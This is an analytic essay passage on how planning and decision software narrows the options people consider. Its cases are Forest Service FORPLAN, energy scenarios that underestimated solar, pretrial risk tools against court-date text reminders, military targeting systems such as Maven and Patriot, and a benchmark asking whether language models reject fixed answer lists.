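So an output missing from FORPLAN was not always missing from the plan. But of the 62 outputs that nobody analyzed, 13 had been identified as issues in at least one forest. Inclusion in FORPLAN also meant little in some cases, because only 14 of the included outputs relied on yield tables that someone had checked against real forest data.

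The Forest Service's plans for later monitoring also had gaps. Each forest had to choose indicator species whose numbers would show how its management affected wildlife. OTA describes a review of 104 plans, 93 of which listed no plants beyond those already officially threatened or endangered. The Chequamegon National Forest in Wisconsin picked the muskellunge, a game fish, as its only ecological indicator for warm-water habitats. But the state stocked the lakes with muskellunge, so the fish could be plentiful even if the habitat was in poor condition.

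### The alternative to clearcutting

Forest planning left out selective cutting, which foresters call uneven-aged management because trees of all ages stay on the same land. The option was known, since the 1976 law allowed clearcutting only where it was the optimal method, which presupposes that there are others.

Uneven-aged management was hard to model. After a clearcut, all the new trees are about the same age, so a planner can look up the expected timber by age in a table. Comparable tables for uneven-aged forests didn't exist, and OTA noted that research and practice had largely ignored such forests. Analysts told Hoekstra and colleagues that FORPLAN could represent uneven-aged prescriptions, but only with difficulty.

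Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because the Forest Service's planning regulations never carried over the legal test for clearcutting. Hoekstra and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, there seemed to be an "unwillingness to objectively look at alternatives to clearcutting" unless appeals or lawsuits forced the issue. I would classify this omission as partly hard to model and partly excluded by policy, or at least by official reluctance. The two probably reinforced each other, since managers collect little data on methods they seldom use, and the lack of data then gives them a respectable reason to leave those methods out of the next model.

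The USDA Forest Service's *Searching for a Common Vision*, a review based on workshops in Portland, Denver and other cities, lists several policy changes made since planning began, many of them outside the planning process. In one, the regional forester in California ordered a one-third reduction in clearcutting.

### Options that planners forgot they had excluded

People at the workshops complained that models "drove planning" when they should have supplemented it. Forest users who questioned the choice of alternatives often heard that FORPLAN had determined them. The review didn't put most of the blame on linear programming. Officials had placed limits on the models beforehand, and one participant said optimization often had little to do with the results.

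These options were excluded by policy, but people lost sight of the exclusion because planning took up to ten years on some forests and staff moved on. In a review for the USDA Forest Service, Teeguarden (1990) reported that the Siuslaw National Forest had not yet released its final plan, but only two of the ten original members of its planning team still worked there. In the survey by Hoekstra and colleagues, 31 of 47 respondents described problems with the records of the analysis, such as lost computer files or unrecorded assumptions. According to *Searching for a Common Vision*, many officials in the final stages had little idea how constrained their model had become.

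An option that one planner deliberately ruled out could therefore be unknown to a successor. So whether an option counts as unknown can change during a single project, and depends on who is asked.

The public saw a narrow range of choices. For the Sequoia National Forest's 1,500-page plan, planners considered 13 alternatives and dropped six, mostly because they were too similar to others or added nothing new. Teeguarden judged that only four of the remaining seven involved significantly different choices, though he allowed that this might reflect realistic pressure for small changes. Staff at several forests wanted to present fewer alternatives next time. The rules had forbidden planners to treat budgets as a constraint, presumably to encourage more creative options. The Sequoia plan needed nearly $20 million, when the forest's budget was about $12 million.

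### The case for FORPLAN

FORPLAN's defenders had a good case. Before 1973 the Forest Service had as many as 48 types of plan for different functions. With a single model, foresters, biologists, hydrologists and archaeologists had to put their concerns in common terms and argue about them together. The model could also compare far more combinations than a person could, and checking that timber sales were sustainable for a century practically required a computer.

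Teeguarden listed 24 kinds of analysis that the planning regulations called for, 19 of which concerned a single forest. FORPLAN could do or contribute to all but three of the 19. The exceptions were estimating how many animals a viable population needs, adding up effects across a region, and coordinating federal, state and private planning. Teeguarden called FORPLAN the best available system. His list strongly supports using FORPLAN to follow the regulations, but it is a weaker defense of the program's ontology. The regulations omitted the legal test for clearcutting, so a score based on them couldn't reflect its absence from FORPLAN.

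The analysts who had to use FORPLAN were frustrated with it, but 37 of 47 thought the Forest Service should keep using it. Some of those 37 wanted to limit it to scheduling timber harvests. Twenty-one analysts said that tools like FORPLAN had helped the agency consider resources together, and ten said they had hindered this.

The agency had also considered a different ontology. An earlier program, the Resource Capability System, organized its analysis by watershed and gave all resources balanced treatment. It was not widely accepted, partly because it emphasized watersheds and partly because it scheduled timber poorly, which would have made it useless to a planner who had to certify a timber harvest. FORPLAN borrowed some of its features but followed the basic approach of a line of timber models, so a planner who wanted to focus on watersheds would have found it too narrow.

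### Solar power in energy scenarios

Events have long surprised energy modelers, too. Governments use energy models to explore how the world might produce energy decades from now. Many are integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate, and are typically used to find the cheapest way to meet a goal.

A cap in such a model can rule out options much as a missing action does. Suppose modelers limit solar power to 20% of electricity because they doubt the grid could handle more. If the price of panels then halves, the model still can't go above 20%, just as changing the damage estimates could never make the flood model recommend relocation.

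The best-documented failure is slightly different, because the models included solar power but projected too little growth. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how often the world will have to replace its solar panels and wind turbines, reports that scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA) consistently underestimated the exponential growth of solar capacity. The study therefore treats the agency's scenario as possibly conservative for solar and adds others, including one in which all energy is renewable.

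The problem remained in November 2026. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its own forecasts of investment costs with scenarios from integrated assessment models. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had higher costs than the median forecast, whereas about half would in an unbiased set. Some scenarios had less renewable capacity in 2040 than the world already has. The scenarios also covered a much narrower range than the forecasts, so anyone who used their spread to measure uncertainty would have been too confident.

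If a model minimizes the cost of energy, its scenarios will include less of any technology with a high assumed cost. If the model also makes solar cheaper as the world builds more of it, building less keeps the price up.

Modelers commonly reply that a scenario, unlike a forecast, works out what would follow from certain assumptions, such as that governments adopt no new policies. If governments then subsidize solar panels, the scenario hasn't failed, because the absence of new policies was an assumption, not a prediction. This is a fair reply to anyone who only compares an old chart with the present. Such a scenario does leave out new policies, but openly and by design.

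However, the reply that a scenario assumed weaker policies, and therefore less solar, doesn't explain the difference in the 2026 comparison. That comparison took the amount of solar and wind in each scenario as given and estimated what it would cost. The study's explanation is that future solar costs depend heavily on current costs and that scenarios go out of date quickly.

Out-of-date costs are wrong data, like the flood town's faulty river gauge, and modelers can correct them with new figures without changing the ontology. Modelers knew about solar power and had no trouble including it. It grew beyond the low scenarios, though they may have slowed investment where officials relied on them.

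### Missed court dates

In the United States, a judge decides what happens to an arrested person until trial. A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely the person is to miss a hearing, usually based on their record and current charge. The judge can then release the person, set conditions such as bail, or keep them in jail.

Suppose one person plans to leave the state before a court date, and another loses paperwork and will forget the date. A tool with no variable for the reason someone might miss court gives both the same 40% chance of missing it. The judge's three choices don't include sending a text reminder the day before.

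Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested how much of the problem in New York City was of the second kind. About 40% of people there with a summons for a minor offense, such as drinking in public, missed their court date. That was roughly 100,000 people in 2015. A missed date leads to an arrest warrant.

The old summons form gave plenty of space to details like the person's height and hair color. The court date was near the bottom, and the warning about a warrant was on the back. Fishbane and colleagues helped the city redesign the form, with the date and place at the top and the warning in bold on the front.

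Police officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, as they used up their old pads or their supervisors handed out new ones. The researchers compared people who got one of an officer's last old forms with people who got one of that officer's first new ones. The new form reduced missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from a starting rate of 47%. Although the forms weren't randomly assigned, an officer's pad runs out for reasons unrelated to the next person's reliability, so this is good evidence that the form caused the change.

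The second study was a randomized trial with the 23,243 people who had given a mobile number, about 11% of those who received the new form. Some got no messages, while the others got three, at seven days, three days and one day before the hearing.

| Messages | Missed court | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | |
| Prompts to make a plan | about 32% | -6.0 points |
| Warnings about the consequences | about 29% | -8.9 points |
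| A mix of both | about 28% | -9.9 points |

Reminders therefore helped a lot, but more than a quarter of the people who got even the best messages still missed court.

None of these trials tested a risk tool. People with these summonses typically don't face detention or bail, so a judge would have had no decision to make about them before the hearing. The trials show that a cheap action can change the probability that such tools treat as a fact about the person. Evidence from more serious cases is needed to show whether it would do so for people who might go to jail.

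### Later trials, including the disappointing ones

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) tested automated text reminders for court dates in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, some of whom faced felony charges, to receive the texts or none. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of clients without texts and 9.7% of those with texts. Over the whole experiment, 6.2% of clients without texts were jailed for missing a court date, compared with 4.8% of those with texts.

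The texts prevented about one jailing for every 70 people sent them. They cost roughly 60 cents per person per case, or about $43 per jailing avoided, not counting the software. The estimate is rough, because the true reduction in the share of people jailed could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

Other results were mixed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues summarize earlier trials by Chivers and Barnes, Lowenkamp and colleagues, Owens and Sloan, and Emanuel and Ho. Emanuel and Ho also offered some defendants help from court staff by text. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if texts had no effect.

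| Trial | People | Missed court without texts | Change with texts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 points | 0.51 |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | -2 points | 0.07 |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 23,243 | 37.9% | -8 points | under 0.001 |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | -8.2 points | under 0.01 |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | -6 points | 0.08 |
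| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | -2.5 points | under 0.01 |

Some of these trials counted warrants and others counted absences, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, five of the six had results in the same direction, and the exception is the smallest. Emanuel and Ho found a large effect on attendance but no significant effect on jail bookings.

J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports that text reminders had no effect on homeless defendants. This is partly because only 35% of those who should have received a text did, but even those who received one did not do significantly better. A person with no transport or a phone that is usually dead needs a different option, and a reminder program can leave that option out just as a risk tool leaves out reminders.

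### Why courts were slow to use reminders

Reminders were a known option. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research on mail and telephone reminders going back to 2000. According to the Cicero Institute's *The Case for Opt-Out Court Notification Systems* (2026), a paper arguing for such programs, courts in Multnomah County, Oregon, tested them as early as 2005. Reminders are also not especially hard to model, since a tool could estimate a person's chance of missing court with and without a reminder once a county had data on both.

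The tools' designers had the narrower job of predicting who would miss court so that a judge could respond. Reminders therefore come closest to an option excluded by policy, although I know of no rule against including them.

There's a decent argument for leaving text reminders out of risk tools. The tools exist to separate people who need different treatment, and a text is cheap enough to send to everyone. Kentucky does roughly this. Law360's *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates* reports that the state's pretrial agency enrolls everyone released before trial in its reminder program, so no tool is needed to choose who gets reminders. But a judge deciding whom to release still needs an accurate estimate of who will miss court. If a county starts sending reminders and keeps a tool based on older records, the tool will overestimate how many people will miss court, and a judge may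 detain someone who would have appeared after getting a text.

Reminders can also supply a state variable that the tool lacked. The Santa Clara messages asked people to confirm that they would attend, and 51% did. Of those, 2.9% got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't confirm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues caution that replying may not cause anyone to attend, because reliable people may be more likely to reply. The reply still helps predict attendance, so a public defender with limited time would do well to telephone the people who haven't answered.

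Fishbane and colleagues suggest another reason for the delay. In their surveys, the public tended to think that people skip court on purpose, which made them less supportive of reminders and more supportive of punishment. Prosecutors, defense lawyers and other professionals were more likely to blame honest mistakes, but policy often followed the public's view. If legislators believe that everyone who misses court is fleeing, they will ask for a tool that predicts flight.

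### What the history can show about cause

Some of the options missing from these models were hard to model, and policy excluded others, but none was clearly unknown when people built the models. Unknown options may still be common, since they leave no record until somebody thinks of them.

It is also hard to show that a model caused people to neglect an option. OTA's full report, *Forest Service Planning* (1992), lists several causes of the Forest Service's emphasis on timber besides the timber model FORPLAN. The laws emphasized physical outputs, and timber is easier to count than other things people value in a forest. With the same laws and records, the agency might have produced similar plans without the model.

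There is some evidence that the model mattered. Of the 47 people who answered Hoekstra and colleagues' survey, 34 said the analysis had a moderate to strong influence on decisions, and some managers reportedly took the results "as gospel". But these are the opinions of people who worked on the analysis.

The closest thing to a comparison is between the program's two versions. Analysts said that the second helped them consider several resources together and that the first did not. But analysts with better training were more likely to switch to the second version, so their forests might have had broader plans with either version.

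The court trials, by contrast, measure the value of reminders quite precisely, but they don't show that risk tools distracted anyone from using them. New York's courts went without reminders for minor summonses even though judges in those cases had no detention decision for a risk tool to inform.

A study could test this more directly by comparing counties that adopted risk tools in different years, just as police officers ran out of old forms on different days. Researchers could record when each county started sending reminders, and check whether adopting a tool delayed this compared with similar counties that hadn't adopted one yet. They would have to account for reforms that introduced tools and reminders together, which could make it look as if the tools sped up reminders when they had no effect.

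## Military targeting and planning aids

The Forest Service had to publish its plans and answer objections to them. A military staff choosing what to attack rarely has to do either, and it may have minutes to choose instead of years. Armed forces do publish manuals, though, and their software suppliers publish a good deal about their products. These documents show fairly clearly how targeting software sets up a decision but contain little about what commanders didn't get to see.

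### How a truck becomes a target

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying rockets and has stopped beside a farmhouse. The commander could order an air strike now, wait until the truck drives away, warn the family to leave, send soldiers to capture the driver, or ask a local leader to persuade the group to hand over its rockets.

US forces make such choices through a targeting cycle. The manual for it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), has six phases.

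| Phase | What people do |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets the purpose, the priorities and the permitted actions |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify possible targets, check them and put them on lists |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match targets with weapons or other means and estimate the effects |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander rules on a prioritized list, and planners assign forces |
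| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan their missions and carry them out |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the results |

The Joint Chiefs define a target as an "entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that is being considered for possible action. Once analysts classify a truck as a target, they open an electronic folder on it. After checking it against the commander's guidance and the law of war, they move it from a list of candidates to a list of validated targets. A unit can then nominate it for a coming period of operations, and the staff combine all the nominations into a draft list ranked by priority. A truck that turns up unexpectedly goes through a faster version of this process.

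In phase 4 the commander approves the draft list, rejects it or approves it with changes. By then the question has narrowed from what to do about the rockets to whether this is the right list. The commander set the wider question in phase 1 and can return to it, but the staff's briefing is about the list. The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders that removing one target can make all the others on a list ineffective. That may well be true of a network of radars, but it means an officer who wants to spare one target has to reconsider the rest.

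### Where the alternatives to a strike come in

The written guidance omits none of the alternatives. The Joint Chiefs tell planners not to arbitrarily exclude any means that could produce the desired effect, and to consider nonlethal means even when lethal ones are allowed. They also say staffs should pursue the commander's objectives "rather than simply servicing a list of targets".

The option of waiting can come up in phase 4, when the commander should consider what intelligence a strike would gain or lose. If the truck might lead a drone to the group's rocket store, the commander has a reason to keep watching it.

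Planners can include warnings in phase 3, as a nonlethal means. In the manual's example, from Afghanistan in 2003, US teams told civilians by radio to avoid an area and also put up posters. An AC-130 gunship then killed eight enemy fighters there, and other teams followed with aid packages and medical help. The warning in this case supported a strike. For a warning to replace a strike, for instance by persuading the driver to abandon the truck, a planner would have to propose it as a means in its own right.

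Talking to a local leader, which the military calls "key leader engagement", also belongs in phase 3. But political leaders decide whether to negotiate with an enemy government, so that option can reach a targeting staff only as guidance in phase 1. A capture would have to enter as a raid or a roadblock, with troops as the means. Planners may have good reasons to reject a capture, since it takes longer than a strike and puts soldiers in danger.

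For a bomb, staff enter an aimpoint, the exact place where it should land. For a nonlethal action, they enter a reference point, which they always attach to a target and also file in the database as an aimpoint. Staff therefore have to record a talk with the village elder as something to do to a target.

Military writers have complained that staffs neglect such options. In *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects*, Salas (2021) wrote that organizations "are not properly structured to provide decision makers with all potential options". Electronic and cyber attacks, for example, take a different amount of time to prepare than bombs, so they may not be ready when the commander has to decide. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires urges planners to get beyond "physical destruction thinking". The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* proposes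 a cycle with the same six phases, but planners develop and prioritize "entities" instead of "targets", and these may be friendly, neutral or hostile.

When Salas made this complaint, only a small group at each major headquarters had the targeting software that US forces now use. The software therefore can't have started the neglect, though it may make the neglect worse.

### What Maven compares

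The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, grew out of that project. The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses public demonstrations, interviews and company documents to explain how the system works.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected Maven to 179 data sources by 2024. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program.

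In the flood model's terms, the available strike forces are the action space, and time, distance and fuel are outcome categories. The choice about the truck might look like this, with invented figures.

| Option | Time | Distance | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | 3 minutes | 8 km | Enough |
| Fighter jet | 9 minutes | 140 km | Must refuel |
| Patrol with a roadblock | 50 minutes | 25 km | Enough |
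| Wait for the truck to leave | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Someone could add the patrol to the list, but it would probably rank last, because no column scores the value of capturing a prisoner who knows where the rockets came from. The levee with the boat landing had the same problem. The software can't rank waiting at all, because waiting doesn't use any strike force.

Real users may see more columns than the public demonstrations show. US procedure also calls for a separate estimate of civilian harm before a strike with conventional weapons, so the staff should still consider the farmhouse even though this table leaves it out.

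Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that users could now go from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" to acting on it in a single system. A course of action normally means a whole plan, but in the demonstrations that CSIS describes, the choice is mostly which aircraft or weapon to use.

The sorting of targets begins before anyone chooses a weapon. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one US Army corps uses image recognition. The detections appear in Maven, and the staff check them against a list of high-payoff targets, those whose loss would most help the commander's plan. The program can mark a truck if it has been trained to recognize trucks, but it cannot determine from a satellite picture whether the driver would surrender if asked.

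Customers can also automate the steps after approval. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that once a person approves a target, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon. In one example, it sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile, so the pilot's remaining choice is whether to fire. Palantir says each military decides how much to automate, within the law.

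### Palantir's Ontology

Palantir uses the word "Ontology", with a capital letter, for the part of its software that describes an organization's world. Palantir's *Core concepts* defines the pieces for Foundry, the company's general data platform. An *object type* is a kind of thing or event, such as an aircraft. *Properties* are its characteristics, and a *link type* is a relationship between two object types. An *action type* is a set of changes that a user can make to the records in one go. A targeting version might contain the following, although these entries are invented:

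```
Object types:  Vehicle, Building, Aircraft
Properties:    location, time last seen, fuel
Link type:     Aircraft assigned to Vehicle
Action types:  nominate as target, assign aircraft, record damage
```

This is close to what the present discussion means by an ontology, with one important difference. Palantir's actions are edits to records, and some of them also set off something outside the database, such as a message to a unit. A commander can therefore do things that have no action type. If the commander telephones the village elder, the software can't stop the call, but it won't suggest it, compare it with a strike or keep a record that later users can learn from. (Elsewhere Palantir calls actions the "kinetic" elements of the Ontology. In this context the word has nothing to do with weapons.)

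Palantir also writes that the Ontology gives a "complete picture" of an organization's world, but the picture can be complete only for the kinds of thing that somebody has defined. With the entries above, a search for everything near the truck would return vehicles, buildings and aircraft. A user might easily make the closed-world assumption again and take those results for everything that matters.

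Less is public about the Ontology inside Maven. Company documents reviewed by CSIS confirm that Maven runs on Palantir's platform, and Blaze Media, which is not a specialist source, describes a "Maven Ontology" of objects, properties and links. The list of action types doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a warning or a request for a roadblock.

### How far users can change it

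Planners using Maven can choose which data to display and write their own display tools, according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024). CSIS describes a tool called Maven Logic that lets people who can't program build and release functions that run on language models.

Changing the Ontology itself takes more authority, at least in Foundry. Palantir's *Ontology permissions* explains that each definition belongs to a project, and a person's role in that project determines whether they can view or edit the definition. Changing what counts as a "Building", for example, requires a role that allows editing. To edit an action type, a person needs editing rights over it and over every type of record that it changes.

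Palantir's *Branching the ontology* describes a safer way to make changes, in which an editor works on a separate copy, called a branch, and submits a proposal for others to review before the changes become part of the main version. Viewers may be able to propose changes too. A post in *Requiring Proposals For All Ontology Changes*, a thread on Palantir's user forum, explains that an organization can let most people propose changes and have a small group of editors approve them.

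Suppose an intelligence officer wants to add "request roadblock" to the list of actions. Someone with editing rights would have to define the action and probably a new object type for patrols. Someone else would have to supply live data on where the patrols are. None of this is technically hard, but the officer may not have editing rights, or enough time to get the changes made before the truck leaves the farmhouse.

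These rules apply to Foundry, and Maven's own settings may differ. AFCEA reports that NATO, which has its own version of Maven, says it controls all the software revisions. That would let NATO as an organization add options, but individual officers may not be able to.

There is some evidence that soldiers can get Maven changed quickly. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises. Soldiers and programmers worked together in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. When soldiers noticed that weather changes made an image-recognition program less accurate, the programmers improved it.

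The developers could presumably add a new option just as fast if someone asked for it. But the general in charge judged them by their progress in making targeting more efficient. This was a sensible way to get useful software, and Probasco credits it with giving the team freedom to change direction. It also gave them little reason to spend a development cycle on roadblocks.

### The Patriot shootdowns

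Patriot, an older US air defense system, tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software misclassified a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet in April, and Patriot crews shot them down, killing all three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The software used the flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they had to fit many different missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and matched to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

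The software could represent friendly aircraft, but its criteria put a jet coming in to land in the same category as a missile diving at the radar, which is an example of harmful state aggregation. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have waited, and the inquiry thought this would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

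The inquiry found several other causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered general threats more than those specific to Iraq. Investigators also criticized the rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles and the arrangements for routing aircraft.

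The Patriot system misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and criticized its largely automatic operation, poor identification equipment and weak links between air defense units. Extensive automation makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

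In *The Triage Trap*, an article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks, US Army Reserve officer and data scientist Talbert (2026) says the crews trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This explanation seems incomplete for the Tornado, because a battery without communications had few other observations to go on. But Talbert is right that the crews did not lack options, since they could have held their fire.

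### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, and the facts about one of them are in dispute. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military has said publicly that Gospel helps produce targets quickly and that an intelligence analyst checks each recommendation. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes both systems among those that journalists and researchers have documented (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

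Most of the public account of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They said Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that about one in ten markings was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

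The Israeli military denied this, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. Several officers gave detailed accounts, but anonymously, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records.

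Even if everything the officers said is true, it is mostly evidence of wrong labels and hasty checks. But they also said that another program alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, and that they often bombed him there because it was easier. On this account, the people in charge knew they could wait until he was away from his family and chose not to. Policy excluded that option, so adding it to the software would have changed nothing.

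### The war in Iran

US forces used Maven on a much larger scale in 2026. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't explain how it arrived at the comparison. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large-scale combat operation that AI really drove, according to an interview summarized in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Palantir sells Maven, but the Pentagon also seems to value it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already uses Maven and that a March memo was intended to give it stable funding.

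A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each decision could have taken longer because regional commands build up databases of targets long before a war and many people work at once. But Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That might be long enough to confirm that the target is a truck, but hardly enough to find out whether a patrol could reach it.

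Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a March post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote that humans would always make the final decision on whether to fire at something and when. That decision covers holding fire and waiting, but whether a commander could do something else, such as warn, capture or negotiate, is a separate question.

### Do target lists crowd out other options?

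Talbert argues that targeting software can create a "triage trap" by filtering out the other options before the commander sees them. The commander then has one bright box on the screen and a few minutes of fuel left. This differs from automation bias, in which people can still see the other options. Telling commanders to be more skeptical wouldn't help much, because they would have nothing to compare the box with.

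He puts most of the blame on institutions. If a military rewards speed and the number of targets its staff process, people will stop looking for alternatives, and software only speeds this up. This fits what Salas wrote about staffs that couldn't prepare all the options in time.

The idea is plausible, but Talbert's examples don't test it very well. The Patriot crews had other options in front of them, as he admits. He says the reporting on Lavender shows that non-strike options may never reach the reviewer, but the reported facts are about how little time reviewers spent. His own example comes from an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI program monitoring a hotel's cameras gave low priority to a side exit, where a man in a simple disguise had slipped out with his head down. An analyst later rewound the video and recognized the man by his uneven walk. Here the software hid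 the right person rather than the right action, and the analyst could correct the mistake because the video was still available.

Some legal scholars have a similar worry, because the law of war obliges attackers to consider certain alternatives. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must choose means and methods that minimize harm to civilians, and must give advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances don't permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take precautions. An officer using a ranked list of aircraft has to remember the warning, because the list doesn't include it. But military lawyers advise on targets throughout the US targeting cycle, and part of their job is to remind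 the officer.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the best case that software could widen the range of options a staff considers. They look at two tasks, supplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling air missions. For ammunition, software could draft a delivery plan in minutes. The staff could use the time saved to respond faster or to spend longer "exploring alternative options", which could let a staff that now has time for one plan compare several.

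Their air example is closer to targeting. US forces take 72 hours to plan a day of flights, and the list of targets closes 36 hours before the day begins. Changing the list later means reassigning aircraft, crews and refueling planes, and each reassignment forces others, so planners can seldom change more than a few targets. Software like that used by parcel companies could work through these changes and show the staff what is possible. Commanders mostly want this for adding urgent targets, but it would also make dropping a target easier.

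Better records could also protect people. Staffs keep many target lists in spreadsheets, and copies at different headquarters stop matching. If a building is moved to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared list would make it more likely that the building is left alone.

Software might also suggest alternatives directly. One proposed use is to alert a regional commander to unusual enemy behavior and suggest ways to "mitigate or deter" it, which could include a show of force or a diplomatic message. In principle, a program could take into account terrain, weather, civilians and the state of both sides' forces, and rank many more plans than a tired staff could. US Army planning guidance allows a commander with very little time to have the staff develop only one course of action, so even a mediocre list of five might be an improvement.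 But a program trained on field manuals and past battles would mostly rank the maneuvers found in them, such as feints, frontal attacks and retreats. Researchers have begun to use war games to test whether language models can propose options outside such a list.

These benefits are forecasts, since the systems in the two case studies don't exist yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders may respond to faster software by cutting the people and time available for judgment, and that officers may stop checking information because they assume the software has checked it. The best-known result so far gives some support to this concern. In exercises, about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That is an impressive reduction in staff, but it doesn't show whether the 20 considered any option that the 2,000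 had missed, or whether they considered fewer.

Researchers have little direct evidence of which options never reached a commander. To identify those options, they would need to know what the software displayed, what the staff had discussed beforehand and what else was possible at the time. Militaries classify most of this information, and a staff has no reason to record an option, such as a roadblock, that nobody suggested. Public figures, such as the 1,000 targets in Iran, count strikes and omit the trucks that a commander decided to keep watching.

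## Whether language models escape fixed option lists

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing, so it can answer questions in ordinary sentences. It can suggest actions without being given a list to choose from. If the flooding town's council asks one what to do about the river, the answer can mention levees, relocation, insurance, or paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood.

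A language model can also avoid the other two ways in which options disappear. If the council mentions that only the bungalows stand on low ground and that people fish from the bank, the model can take both into account, even though no designer created a state variable or an outcome category for them. In principle, its action space includes any action that someone can describe in words.

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that a language model may suggest options that people couldn't have identified from the information they had. The paper's example is drug development, where AI already proposes new drugs, though chemists still have to test them in the laboratory. Language models also named six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain left off its list. But neither example shows how often a model suggests a good option that the experts on a case had missed. To measure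 this, researchers would have to record the experts' own options before showing them the model's, then ask other experts to judge both sets without knowing where each option came from.

### Letting a model reject the list

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) includes a small, indirect test of whether language models object to fixed options. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, each with a fixed set of answers. In the arms-control scenarios, for instance, a state can either cooperate with an agreement or not. Eight models answered thousands of versions of these scenarios, five times each, and almost never objected to the choices. GLM, which had the most invalid answers, failed or refused to answer about 205 of 47,570 times, less than half a percent.

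The researchers then reran 17 of the scenarios with an extra answer, "None of the above", and let the models write what they would recommend instead.

| Subject | Rejected the listed answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 12 of 64 | 19% |
| Arms control | 14 of 24 | 58% |
| Building nuclear weapons, or stopping others | 14 of 48 | 29% |

All 14 alternatives in arms control were to cooperate on certain conditions. This is an ordinary negotiating position, but neither of the listed answers expresses it. In the main test, GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. Some of that apparent hostility to arms control may come from the list, because a model that favored conditional cooperation had to answer yes or no. The evidence is thin, though, since the 24 answers came from only three scenarios.

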